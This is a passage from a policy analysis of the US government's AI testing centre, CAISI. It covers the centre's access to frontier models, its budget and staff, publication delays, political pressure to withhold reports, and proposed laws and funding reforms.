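Cooperation allows measurement to happen earlier and improves it. For example, CAISI could turn off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, but its safeguards block 15 of those 80. A tester with ordinary access would record 65% and underestimate what the model can do.

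A developer that declines to give CAISI access to a model before release breaks no law. CAISI could still buy access after the release, like any customer, but it would learn less and learn it later. Face recognition developers cannot withdraw once NIST has their software, but public descriptions of the frontier agreements mention no such rule. A developer might therefore offer only the models it expects to do well.

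Refusing could still be unwise, because the government can pressure a company in other ways. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But such pressure depends on who is in office and what they want.

Buying power gives the government steadier leverage. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. The government first benchmarked computers for the same reason. An agency can refuse to buy an untested model, though this matters little to a developer that sells mostly to the public.

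The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine its provider. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that the government was considering a legal requirement for testing before release.

### A budget of ten million dollars

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer puts the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

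The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* shows that NIST had committed $6.2 million of the loan and repayment was 20% complete. The loan can pay for equipment or a short project but is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

Staff are probably the main constraint. If one attempt at the simulated network attack uses 100 million tokens at an average of $5 per million, it costs $500. Forty attempts by each of ten models would then cost $200,000, or 2% of the $10 million yearly budget. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, 40 employees would use the entire budget.

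Government salaries also make recruiting hard. The Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, notes that leading AI companies pay top scientists many times what the federal government can. The centre still has a strong technical reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI. But people have left, and NIST as a whole has cut staff. The British institute has more than three times as many employees as the centre.

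Transformer also reports a difference in results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. This suggests that the British institute gets more done. However, developers choose what to include in these documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

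Leadership has been unstable too. Chris Fall replaced Burns in late April 2026 and resigned in August. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST only at the end of June, became acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

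In July, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that, despite the changes in leadership, it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. The changes are more likely to do harm later, because developers may hesitate to share sensitive models with an office whose leaders and duties could change within months.

### A month to publish, ninety days to comment

The centre can test a model quickly if it already has the benchmarks. Guidance on how to test takes much longer.

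| Work | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | Model released 16 July 2026 | Published 23 July | 7 |
| Full assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model released 16 June 2026 | Published 17 July | 31 |
| Guidance on measuring uplift | Draft published 24 November 2026 | Comments close 22 February 2027 | 90 for comments alone |
| Guidance on automated benchmarks | Draft published 30 January 2026 | No final version found by early December | More than 300 |

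According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI completed the assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. CAISI has not explained the nine-day delay, but the report, dated 8 July, gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day of publication, so someone was still editing it that day.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the day before the GLM-5.2 report appeared. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same cybersecurity tests. The GLM-5.2 report was still useful, since companies keep using a model after a better one comes out, but it no longer covered the strongest Chinese competitor.

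American developers also release models quickly. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 4.8 by early July, averaging no more than about two and a half months between versions. If a report takes 31 days, a buyer has about six weeks to use it before the next version arrives.

Testing before release would help. The June order asks developers to offer models to the government up to 30 days in advance, while an earlier draft reportedly said 90. With 30 days' access, CAISI could have completed its GLM-5.2 assessment before the model's release, but if publication had taken as long as it did, the results would have appeared a day after release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply.

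Nobody can design a good new benchmark in 30 days, so a public evaluator needs a stock of unused tests, which takes regular funding. The delays in guidance matter less, because a method for calculating standard errors does not go out of date when a new model appears.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its tests and share the results within the government.

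Publishing some results is risky. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and even a ranking could help a criminal choose a model. But these risks are a weak reason to withhold scores in mathematics or ordinary programming. They are also a weaker reason to withhold results for open-weight Chinese models, which criminals can download and compare themselves.

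Budd objected that open findings benefit the whole research community and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The letter supported the National Security Agency's role but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped.

By then, publication had partly resumed. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 38 days after the Journal's story and included scores for American models. The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. NIST's listings up to early December show no newer model assessment. ABC News wrote on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That was fair for the model reports, but NIST published the centre's draft on uplift later that month.

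UK AISI has continued to publish findings about American models. In July 2026 it published a comparison of open-weight and closed models, and in September it reported on how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulations.

The United States has also kept its testing rules secret. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would begin using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

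The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) wrote that these pages revealed the framework "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

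Secret rules are a more serious problem for measurement than secret questions. NIST keeps its face photographs secret but publishes the metrics, so outsiders can judge what a score means. Under the new framework, a developer could truthfully announce that its model had passed the government's test, and customers could not find out what the model had done.

### Loss of independence or gain in influence

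White House officials became involved in running the centre in about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. At that time Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

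In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress results to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

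Moving CAISI's leaders may increase the centre's influence, which was small before. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model in question only days before the government took the model offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. The main participants were presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the move. If the centre's leaders work beside the people who make such decisions, their measurements may have more effect.

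The British institute's experience suggests that an agency can be close to government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and an interim director appointed in September 2025 came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. But most of the companies whose models it criticises are American, so its findings are less awkward for its own government than CAISI's would be for the US government.

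An adviser can be useful in private without being independent, provided the advice is accurate, but a public score is useful only if readers believe the agency would also have published an unwelcome one. The centre has probably gained some influence and lost some public credibility, though no account so far describes an altered result. A critical report on a leading American model would do much to restore confidence.

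### A law and a larger budget

No statute sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can change or end them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would write them into law and raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding that amount. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

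A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and give the centre a role in licensing independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes another bill, which one congressman hoped a committee would take up in September. None of these bills appears to have become law.

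Even $20 million would be only about a quarter of the British budget, while $100 million would exceed it. An authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the smaller increase to let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". More money would pay for staff and new benchmarks, but it would not make a reluctant developer cooperate or let the centre publish.

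Congress could pass a law that requires developers above a certain size to give the centre access to their models before release and sets a deadline for publishing scores. Writing only the centre's present duties into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not guarantee access or speed up publication.

Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting growth could conflict with rigorous testing. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with secret work. Moving there would give the centre better access to classified knowledge, but the centre might publish less and would lose its close connection with NIST's measurement specialists.

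### A foundation and outside evaluators

The Institute for Progress proposes a charitable foundation for NIST, like those that support several other federal research agencies. The foundation could fund fellowships that pay closer to industry salaries and start projects without waiting for the yearly budget. A bill to create one, the EPIC Act, had passed the House Science Committee when the Institute wrote.

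Existing foundations have raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar they received. This average may be a poor guide to what NIST could expect, because one unusual success can greatly increase an average. The CDC Foundation, for instance, raised nearly $600 million early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

Conflicts of interest are a greater concern, and the Institute wants safeguards against them. The obvious donors to an AI testing programme are the companies whose models it would test, and a fellow paid by one of them could hardly appear neutral. A foundation would be more suitable for NIST's work on quantum computers or drug manufacturing, or for AI projects with donors who don't develop models.

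The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest on tests run by developers or by firms they choose. An evaluator that criticises a client may lose that client, so separating the choice of tester from the payment would help. The clearinghouse would still need someone to guarantee evaluators access to the models.

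### Separating secret from public results

Budd's compromise, in which the National Security Agency and CAISI work together and CAISI publishes what it can, would be cheaper than any of these reforms. CAISI has already done something similar with PortBench, publishing the scores but not the tasks. For a dangerous capability, it could publish the method, an overall score and the margin of error, and keep the attack details secret.

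Deciding what to withhold is difficult. Suppose two equally good models each win five of ten benchmarks. If officials release only the five that the American model won, every published figure is correct, but readers will conclude that it is better at everything. Officials may do this unintentionally because they find good news easier to approve.

The centre could prevent this by announcing, before each test, which benchmarks it will use and which scores it will publish. It announced the benchmarks in advance for DeepSeek V4. If officials later withheld a promised score for security reasons, the centre could list the benchmark and note that the result was classified, so readers would know how many results were missing.
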